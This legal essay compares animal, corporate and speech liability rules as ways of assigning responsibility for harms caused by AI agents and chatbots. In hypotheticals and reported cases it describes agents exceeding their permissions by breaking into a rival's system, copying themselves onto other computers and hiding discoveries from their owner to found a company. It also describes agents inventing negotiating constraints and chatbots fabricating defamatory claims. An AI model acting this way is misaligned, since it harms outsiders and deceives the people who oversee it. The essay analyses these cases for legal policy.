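The developer's role is a bigger difference. Nobody designs an animal, and a breeder who influences a puppy's temperament normally has no further role once the buyer becomes its keeper, whereas a developer trains the model, often keeps changing it and may run it on its own computers. The equivalent would be a breeder who boarded the dog, retrained it overnight and hired it out during the day. Under the Animals Act, that breeder would be a keeper because they owned the dog, and a customer out walking it would also be a keeper. Krook makes only the user a keeper and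 deals with developers through other rules, including strict liability offences for risks to society as a whole. A closer copy of the Act would let a victim claim against both the user and the developer.

A dog's first bite warns one household, but AI models are copied. If a model misbehaves at one company, every other company using it has reason to expect the same, and the developer is the most likely to hear about it first. A rule that treated each copy as a separate dog and excused the first harm it caused would excuse thousands of harms from a single known fault. Developers also replace their models often, and each new version has no record. If courts treated it as a new variety, they might disregard everything people had learned about the old one. It would be better to presume that a known tendency persists until the developer produces evidence that training has removed it.

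Krook notes that agents may also copy themselves onto other computers. The rule on abandoned animals would be useful here, because the last keeper would remain liable for a runaway copy until someone else took it over.

### Strict liability without knowledge

Some scholars would treat the most capable AI systems more like tigers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing them to keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite. US courts impose strict liability for *abnormally dangerous* activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. In a 2024 essay, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests that courts could put training and deploying unpredictable and uncontrollable AI systems in this category.

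Weil's larger concern is catastrophe. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason to prevent one. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to make developers pay for some of that risk before a disaster happens. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil added compulsory insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

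The argument for strict liability also applies to smaller harms. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. When a risk remains despite reasonable care, the operator gets the agent's benefits while a stranger bears the remaining losses. Mirvahedy would have been such a stranger under a negligence rule, because the Henleys' fencing was adequate and he recovered nothing in negligence.

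One objection is that most agents do not fit the category of abnormally dangerous activities. Few companies train the most capable models, but many use agents to write letters and book deliveries, and an activity that common rarely qualifies. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey expect that strict liability will be right for some AI harms and negligence or product liability for others. Yao discusses the law professor David Vladeck's suggestion that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI. Yao accepts strict liability for defects in simple tools and for cases where no record of the interaction survives, but otherwise wants courts to examine how the people and the agent divided the planning.

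Others worry that liability will hold back innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that US law limited liability for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. The rocket example is weaker than it looks, because US launch companies generally have to insure against harm to the public. But strict liability does cost careful people money. A woman who ran a livery yard at the time of *Mirvahedy* told Horse & Hound that her insurance "doubled overnight". A large developer could afford such an increase more easily than a small courier company, which is another reason to make developers keepers too.

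### The courier's agent before and after a first incident

Suppose Parliament applied section 2(2) to AI agents word for word, and the section covered financial loss. The courier company's agent, which has never caused trouble before, breaks into the rival's booking system. Agents do this mainly when a restriction blocks their goal, so the tendency appears in particular circumstances, like a horse's panic. In 2024 the company could probably have said it knew of no such tendency. After the intrusions of 2026 it would find it hard to say so, and it could be liable for its agent's first intrusion without having been careless.

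Language models make things up in all kinds of tasks. If that is a constant feature of the technology, it resembles the cow's weight, and the company would, strangely, escape liability for the false letter because the fault is so common. The rival would have to show that agents are more likely to generate falsehoods in particular circumstances, such as when they are instructed to win business. A sensible statute for AI would leave this requirement out.

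After the first break-in, the company knows what its agent does. If it restarts the agent with the same model and broadly the same permissions, it will be liable for the next break-in even if it has added every reasonable safeguard. But if only the individual agent's record counted, the rival, as the first victim, would bear its own loss, and only later victims could recover theirs.

The Act's rule on straying livestock may suit the intrusion better. If cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and damage it, whoever possesses them must pay, regardless of fault or knowledge. They cannot escape liability merely because the neighbour could have put up a fence, so by analogy the courier company could not blame the rival for weak passwords. But the rule covers damage to land and property and the cost of keeping the animals until someone collects them, so the rival might recover the cost of repairing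 its booking system, but probably not the value of the customers it lost.

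## Corporations: organisations that act only through others

An animal's keeper can be liable regardless of what the animal intended. Many other wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, and a company has no mind of its own. Regulation Tomorrow's *The corporate criminal liability options paper* (2022) explains that a company can act only through natural persons, so courts need rules of *attribution*, which treat one party's act or state of mind as another's. Some scholars think the same rules could be applied to AI agents.

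### Finding a company's mind in English law

In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at a reduced price of 2s 11d. When the discounted packets ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones at 3s 11d and did not tell the manager. The manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book for that morning without checking the washing powder. A pensioner paid the full price and complained, and Tesco was prosecuted under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968.

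The Act gave a defence to anyone who had taken all reasonable precautions and could show that the offence was due to "another person". In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords acquitted the company because it had a proper system of supervision and the manager counted as another person, even though he ran the shop. Three layers of supervisors stood between him and the board. Only people at or near the top counted as the company itself, and lawyers came to call them its *directing mind and will*.

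This test favours large firms. The owner of a corner shop usually knows what is on its price labels, but the directors of a chain with hundreds of stores do not. In Hansard (1971), one MP complained that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". Slaughter and May's *Adding to the patchwork rather than wholesale revolution* cites a 2018 case against Barclays in which not even the chief executive and the finance chief were the bank's directing mind for the conduct in question.

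The Privy Council relaxed the test in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong firm, had used money it managed to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. Anyone who knew they held such a stake had to disclose it. Meridian's board did not know about the purchase, but the court held that Meridian knew because its chief investment officer did. Otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by not telling its directors. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules that determine whose acts and knowledge count. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court likewise held that attribution depends on the nature and context of the claim. In criminal cases, however, English courts kept *Tesco* as the default and used the flexible approach only when a statute required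 it, according to IndiaCorpLaw's *Court of Appeal* (2011).

Parliament has since gone further. Under a 2023 statute, a company commits an economic crime, such as fraud, if one of its senior managers does so while acting within their actual or apparent authority. On 29 June 2026 the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to all offences. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their title. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that good compliance procedures are no defence, and that a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of its manager's crime. The Northwich manager would probably still not count as a senior manager, because one shop is not a substantial part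 of Tesco's business.

### The American rule

US federal courts hold corporations liable for the acts of employees much further down the hierarchy. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railway argued that its board had never authorised this and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the railway's conviction, reasoning that corporations carried on most of the country's business and that immunity would leave the government with no effective way to control them.

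Under the modern version of the rule, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. It can be guilty even if it forbade the conduct. The Law Commission, which advises the UK government on law reform, rejected this approach in 2022.

### When no human being knew

The English and American rules differ over whose state of mind counts, but under all of them it must be a human being's. If nobody at the courier company, however junior, knew that the agent's letter was false, the company did not know either.

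Courts can sometimes combine what several people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. At the courier company, one employee might have read test results showing that the agent invents claims, while another knew that nobody checked its letters. Combining their knowledge would mean the company knew that false letters might go out. The company still would not have known that this letter was false, because nobody knew that.

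Blycha, Myint and colleagues believe that staff at most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). They argue that directors still ought to know about the resulting harm. That may be enough for negligence, but not for an offence that requires actual knowledge.

When no human had the required state of mind, prosecutors must mostly rely on offences that do not require one, such as many environmental and regulatory breaches. The UK's newer offence of failing to prevent fraud does not solve this problem, because a person associated with the company must first commit the fraud. Australian federal law comes closest to recognising a state of mind that belongs to the company itself. It allows a court to find intention, knowledge or recklessness in a *corporate culture* that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This could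 apply to a company that rewarded its agents for winning customers and ignored reports of lies, although an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the forbidden act.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, try to avoid this difficulty by redefining legal intent. They argue that findings of intent have never simply described someone's inner state. In a well-known 1954 Virginia case, a man who signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Corporations can be convicted of crimes even though they have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then hold the people and companies behind it responsible, without deciding whether the system has a mind.

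They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

1. how far the system acted on its own initiative;
2. whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
3. whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
4. how hard its behaviour is to explain;
5. how risky the setting was.

The law firm commentary *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the factors as useful for organising a case but not yet a recognised legal test.

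Gervais and Nay support the approach with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web service despite missing software, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They made up budget limits and cost constraints without being told to bluff. If this is typical, a company that sends an agent to negotiate can expect some deception. The evidence is fairly weak, though. An invented budget limit is a much milder lie than a false claim of insolvency, and Claude Code, a coding agent, designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human direction.

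The comparison with corporations is also weaker than Gervais and Nay suggest. Until now, courts have mostly attributed to a company a state of mind that a person had, as when they attribute to Meridian what somebody there knew. If a court inferred an intention from an AI agent's behaviour and attributed it to the courier company, it would be creating a state of mind that no human had.

That may be acceptable when the result is an order to pay compensation, but Gervais and Nay refuse to go so far in criminal law. They would ask instead whether the people who deployed the system were *reckless*, meaning that they consciously ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk, or whether they deliberately avoided finding out. People can have either state of mind before the agent acts. A manager at the courier company who had seen the agent lie in tests and released it anyway might be reckless, and under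 the 2026 Act that manager's guilt could become the company's, though some offences require more than recklessness.

Gervais and Nay argue that attribution does not treat AI systems as legal persons, because it applies to one doctrine at a time rather than giving them rights and duties across the whole of the law, and it leaves responsibility with a human being or company.

### Shareholders and parent companies

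Attribution determines what a company did and knew, but the people who own and control the company are not normally liable for its wrongs. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. This lets people invest in businesses they do not run. It also protects a sole shareholder who makes every decision, which is a difficulty for the argument from control because the law deliberately lets that person control the company without being liable for what it does.

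Courts sometimes ignore the company and hold its owners liable, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. They usually require something close to fraud or evasion. It is often easier to show that a parent company itself did something wrong.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had run. The pollution statute made a plant's "operator" liable. The Supreme Court held that a parent is an operator only if it has itself managed or directed operations specifically related to pollution. Owning a subsidiary and supervising it in the usual way is not enough. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at the role of one man who worked only for the parent and had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs.

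English law is somewhat more generous to victims. In *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said that a copper mine had polluted their water, and sued the mining company and its parent in London. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It held that a parent can owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may owe a duty even if it does not do so. The parties settled in 2021 without an admission of liability, so no court decided whether the parent had been careless.

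Both rulings are useful models for cases where a developer runs agents through a subsidiary. If the developer's own engineers chose the agent's permissions and watched its activity, the developer would be answering for its own conduct. Under *Vedanta*, a published promise to monitor all agents across the group might also make it responsible. But both rulings give some protection to a parent that stays out of its subsidiary's affairs, even though the parent may be the only company able to supervise AI agents competently.

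### Control persons

US securities law avoids part of this problem. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, anyone who controls a person liable under the Act is liable to the same extent, and the victim can recover the whole loss from either. The controller escapes liability only if it acted in good faith and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines control as the power to direct a person's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means.

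Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act comes closer than any other existing statute to separating control from authorship. In *Janus*, the Supreme Court refused to treat an influential adviser as the maker of a false statement, partly because Congress had already made controllers liable under section 20(a). A person who controls the maker of a false statement can therefore be liable for it without having made it.

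In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), a sales representative for a brokerage firm stole his clients' money. The firm called him an independent contractor, but a federal appeals court held that the firm was still his control person. To establish good faith, the firm would have to show that it had maintained and enforced a reasonable system of supervision. Some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, also require the victim to show that the controller culpably took part in the violation, which brings back much of the inquiry into fault.

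Section 20(a) could not apply to an AI agent, because the agent is not a person and cannot be "liable". Legislators would have to write a new rule for outputs that would be unlawful if a person had produced them. The courier company would then be liable for the false letter unless it proved that it had supervised the agent properly. Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because it has the records. But if it had taken every reasonable precaution, it would win and the rival would bear the loss. Section 20(a) therefore supports presuming that whoever has control is liable unless they prove they took reasonable care, but not the stricter rule that control alone is enough.

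### Companies directed by an algorithm

So far, people have directed the company and the AI agent has worked for it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing US law may let an algorithm direct a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes the steps. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. She signs an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever the algorithm decides, and then withdraws. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and be sued, even though it has no members and nobody has made the algorithm a legal person.

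It is unclear whether such a company could last. Under a model statute for US states, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member, although Fagan thinks the operating agreement can probably override this. New York allows 180 days, or another period if the agreement sets one. Ordinary corporations are less suitable, since Delaware requires every director to be human. Gervais and Nay say that AI systems can already lawfully operate LLCs in several states, while Fagan considers the legal status of memberless LLCs uncertain. The founder could avoid the question by remaining a member, and limited liability would still protect her.

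Fagan asks what should happen if an AI system sets up a business that nobody asked for. In his example, Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI searches patent records for gaps between existing inventions. It withholds some of its discoveries from Parent, creates a company called Orphan, Inc. and sells medical software based on those discoveries. Fagan thinks present law would prevent this, because a corporation needs human directors. If the law changed, he would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent by the doctrine of *accession*, under which the owner of a cow, for example, also owns its calf. Parent could also be strictly liable for what its AI did, even if Parent could not have foreseen or prevented losing control of it.

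Fagan's solution works as long as someone can trace the agent to its owner. An owner might hide the connection by making the agent look like an independent business that secretly sends its profits to the owner. For agents that nobody can trace, Fagan would let the first person to take control become the owner, as with a wild animal, and would offer a bounty if the agent were not worth capturing. This would give future victims someone to sue. It would do little for people the agent had already harmed, because the new owner had no control at the time, and few people would take over an agent if its old debts came with it.

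### A thinly funded company in the middle

A developer can also do much the same thing openly, through an ordinary subsidiary. In a new version of the courier case, the developer forms Winback LLC with $10,000 in the bank. Winback runs the agent, chooses its permissions and sells its services to the courier company. It sends its profits to the developer every month. The agent then causes the rival the same $200,000 of harm.

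Even if Winback is liable, it can pay only a twentieth of the loss. The courier company has a better argument than before, because it hired an outside business and did not set the agent's permissions. The developer will say that it is only a shareholder.

The rival could ask a court to pierce the veil, but *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is a discouraging precedent. A New York taxi that ran over a pedestrian belonged to a company with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. The company's main shareholder had set up ten such companies. The state's highest court held that dividing up the business and buying the minimum insurance was not enough to make him personally liable. The rival's case would be stronger if Winback's monthly payments to the developer left Winback unable to pay its debts, but it might still fail.

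A claim based on the developer's own involvement is more promising, particularly if its engineers monitored the agent or decided how to respond to earlier lies. But in the United States, the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses in negligence could defeat it. A rule modelled on section 20(a) would suit the rival better. The developer has the power to direct Winback's management, so it would have to pay unless it proved good faith. Legislators could add that anyone who leaves an operator without enough money to pay for the harm its agents can be expected to cause is not acting in good faith.

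They could also require every operator to carry insurance, as drivers must. The rival would then be paid without having to prove who controlled Winback. But the taxi company in *Walkovszky* was insured too, for $10,000, which would not have covered the loss from one letter. The required amount would therefore have to reflect how much harm an agent can do.

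## Software that makes statements: whether the words are the operator's own

A company is responsible for a salesman's lie because the salesman is a person who speaks for it. In several recent cases, a program rather than a person composed the false sentence, and judges had to decide whether the company running it had made a statement. German courts have gone furthest in holding that it had.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

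Google often answers a search with an *AI Overview*, a short text that its AI system composes and that appears above the list of links. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishing house and a subsidiary to companies that trick people into paid subscriptions. It also contained claims that they ignored letters, demanded money from customers who had already paid, and kept changing their names to avoid identification. Six days later a second search produced a similar text, with the added claim that the shop billed people after telephone calls that never took place.

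The publishers had nothing to do with those other companies. The first source cited in both texts was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. On 2 February their lawyer emailed Google, which replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The publishers used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked them for more information.

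On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making nearly all of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German law distinguishes two kinds of *interferer*, and the case depended on which kind Google was. A direct interferer causes the harm through its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes. Munich Regional Court I noted that neither has to be at fault, because the remedy is an order to stop rather than compensation. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because a search engine automatically displays other people's information, and that it therefore had to act only once somebody had shown it an obvious violation of the law. The court held that the AI Overviews were Google's own content and that Google was a direct interferer.

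PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, finds three grounds in the judgment. The first is that the AI system did more than list results. It answered the question, arranged the material under headings such as the features of the alleged scam, and advised readers what to do, using a structure that none of the sources had. Under this ground, the court also attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone could influence its algorithms.

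The second ground was the most important. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or contained the claim that they kept switching names between them. Those statements first appeared in the AI Overview.

The third ground is a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had not made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, no one would answer for a claim whose falsity took investigation to establish. This is a practical case of the responsibility gap. The gap explains why someone should answer for such claims, but the reason it should be Google is that Google controls the system.

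The second ground would not cover an AI Overview that accurately repeats a lie from someone else's website. But the court went further than that ground required. Some of the claims may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made even those its own by rewording them.

### Why the older search cases did not protect Google

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases. In 2018 that court held that a search company need not check pages before listing them and must act only when a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages. In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions that its own program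 generated, but only once Google knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights.

The Munich judges accepted both decisions but distinguished them from the case before them, for three reasons. People can manage without AI Overviews, because the search links already make the internet usable. Google can compare an AI Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. And an AI Overview answers a question, while autocomplete only suggests one.

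Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that, under press law, a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if a careful reader would have found the truth on an inside page. It added that AI Overviews would be of little use if people had to check every link. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that Google now puts a notice about possible mistakes at the end, in small grey type. The law firm doubts that this is prominent enough to change the result.

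The ruling is narrower than many reports suggested. The judges left open whether Google has to check a statement only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. They did reject the idea that Google only has to act on *obvious* violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose words they are.

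TCI Law broadly agrees with the court but sees a practical difficulty. The safest way for Google to avoid false accusations without waiting for complaints would be to stop its AI from writing anything negative about a company. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a fraud would then get no useful answer. The difficulty is real because Google publishes too many answers for any staff to read in advance. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI Overviews were right 91% of the time. At that rate, Google still publishes millions of wrong answers an hour, though most of them harm nobody.

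### Google's words, but nobody's conviction

German law protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact, and an opinion need not be reasonable or well founded to be protected. The court classed the claim that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion but still ruled against Google on it, mainly because the opinion rested on the invented connection with the other companies.

The judges' second reason was that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express any person's conviction. They regarded AI search as mainly a commercial activity for Google and only secondarily a contribution to public debate. Google is therefore responsible for the words as their speaker but gets less protection for them than a speaker usually does.

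The court's two findings are consistent because they answer different questions. It first asked who must answer for the text, and looked at who had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, which was Google. It then asked how much weight the freedom to publish the text deserved, and looked for a person who believed the text, but there was none. The reasoning about responsibility is close to the argument from control, although the judges did not put it that way. They called the AI Overview Google's "own" statement, and Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes their reasoning as a finding of authorship. That reasoning works more like the rule that an employer is "considered" the author of what its staff write. It also resembles *Janus*, where authority over a statement decided who had made it.

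The second half of the result is less secure. Newspapers are businesses too, and German courts do not discount their opinions for that reason. The false factual basis would probably have decided the case on its own, so it is unclear how a court would treat a harsh AI-written opinion based on true facts.

Google won on two points. The first concerned an AI Overview that connected the publishers with a debt collection agency. The court did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. Google did have to prove the more damaging claims, such as that the publishers demanded payment twice, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The second point concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions unethically, which neither text stated. Readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, and a court cannot forbid a conclusion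 unless the text forces readers to draw it. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

The order is provisional. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and in June it told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final". TCI Law says it is not known whether Google appealed. Even without an appeal, a court could examine the dispute again in full proceedings.

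### Other German courts

Two courts had considered similar questions in September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but PPC Land reports that it dismissed the claim because the text was not false. A Hamburg court prohibited xAI from spreading a false statement by its chatbot Grok that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. Vetrugno treats these cases and the Munich ruling as one developing line of case law, though they rest on different statutes.

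The fullest discussion of autonomy came from the Higher Regional Court in Hamm on 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were and offered an appointment. In reply to further questions, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. The doctors had no specialist qualification, and the website had never claimed that they did.

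The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. A contractor had built it and, according to the company, had trained it only on accurate material. Even assuming all this, the judges found against the company. They called the chatbot a technical tool over which the company had sufficient power. As proof, they noted that after the complaint the company quickly had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally and fitted with a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

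In the terms used earlier, the company did not direct the answers but could set limits on them, as the later repair proves. The repair doesn't prove that the company could have known beforehand which limit it needed, since almost any error is easy to block once someone has found it. The judges wrote that the company would be liable even if liability required carelessness, because people considering cosmetic procedures were bound to ask about qualifications, and a careful company would have tested for that question. They left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

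The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, so the federal court had not ruled by then. In September a court in Aachen was still following the Munich court. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search, had attributed another man's prosecution for sexual coercion to a doctor and former clinic director. Google refused to delete the claim. The Aachen judges granted an injunction without hearing Google first, and suggested that Google could check such claims by putting the victim's objections to its own AI.

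Courts have disagreed about whether AI Overviews are Google's own statements. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court considered AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the judges did not regard this as Google's own use of the trademarks, because users would see a summary of other people's websites. Grünecker, another law firm, prefers this approach. It points out that search engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically, and argues that doing so in full sentences should not by itself make a search company a publisher.

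The Berlin and Munich rulings are easier to reconcile than Grünecker suggests. In Berlin a link supported each statement, and trademark law depends on whether a company is advertising its own goods. In Munich the central claims had no source. A court could follow both rulings by treating accurate summaries as the websites' content and invented claims as Google's. It would still have to decide how to treat the many summaries that distort their sources without inventing anything.

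### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case on chatbots is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and the passenger took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

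Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The often-quoted phrase "separate legal entity" comes from the tribunal's summary of what that argument implied. The tribunal member called it a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

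DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats *Moffatt* and the Hamm decision as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed text. Both judgments reject the defence that some US bills would rule out by statute. But the *Moffatt* tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not merely because it controlled the chatbot. The case was also easy, because the chatbot was describing the airline's own rules to a customer, and an airline can't plausibly claim not to know its own fares.

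### Section 230 and who creates content

In the United States, the first question is often whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks the claim. Schneier explains that the statute builds on an older distinction between telephone companies, which carry whatever people say and are not liable for it, and newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. Section 230 puts websites largely in the same position as telephone companies by barring courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

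Section 230 does not protect a service from claims about information that the service is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding flatmates made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court held that the website had helped to develop the answers, so Section 230 did not protect it from a discrimination claim about them. The website kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

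When a chatbot invents a statement, no other person supplied the information, so Section 230, read naturally, does not apply. Justice Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the politicians who wrote the section have said the same. An accurate AI summary of someone's website is harder to classify, because the information came from someone else. US courts could draw the line roughly where the Munich and Berlin rulings together draw it in Germany.

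### Two US defamation cases

If Section 230 does not apply, the claimant still has to prove defamation. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how much harder that can be than obtaining a German injunction. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. It then generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who had a copy of the lawsuit, soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

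A state judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the text as fact, because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes and Riehl himself did not believe what he read. Second, Walters had failed to prove fault. As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but he had not shown even negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors. Third, he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

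The judge hardly needed to decide whose words they were, and she did not hold that they belonged to nobody. On negligence, she rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is careless in itself. Accepting it would in effect have imposed strict liability. Her first ground is hard to reconcile with the rulings in Munich and Hamm, where the judges refused to assume that people distrust AI. The difference is partly that Riehl had the original document in front of him, whereas someone choosing a surgeon usually does not.

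A claimant with real losses could test the law better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had in fact sued other solar companies. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it wants more than $100 million. It would probably count as a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence. The parties first disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case, and by November 2025 no court had decided whether Google was liable. Schneier mentions a similar claim in Ontario by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom an AI Overview had falsely identified as a sex offender.

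### Speech or product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app. Her claims included negligence and product liability. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write, as it protects films and video games.

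The judge let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She quoted Justice Barrett's 2024 question about whether a platform still expresses anything when it leaves content decisions to an AI.

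The judge let Garcia bring a product liability claim for defects in the app's design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for the ideas a chatbot expressed. This lets a claimant avoid the question of who was speaking, because a manufacturer is liable for a faulty design even if nobody wrote the words. But the distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply, because a chatbot's tendency to keep a lonely teenager talking is a design choice that appears only in its words. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

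### Whether companies claim the rights and refuse the duties

Schneier objects to companies that honour their chatbots' statements when it suits them and otherwise disavow them. A broader criticism is that technology companies claim a speaker's rights while denying that they have a speaker's duties.

The history of search gives it some support. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), Google defeated a claim by arguing that its rankings were its own opinions, which the First Amendment protected. In other cases it has relied on Section 230, under which search results are other people's information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to let a company claim both protections. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's algorithm showed her videos of a dangerous "challenge". The judges reasoned that if TikTok's choice of videos is its own expression, Section 230 does not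 protect that choice, because it covers only other people's expression. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in 2025, in a case against Facebook's owner.

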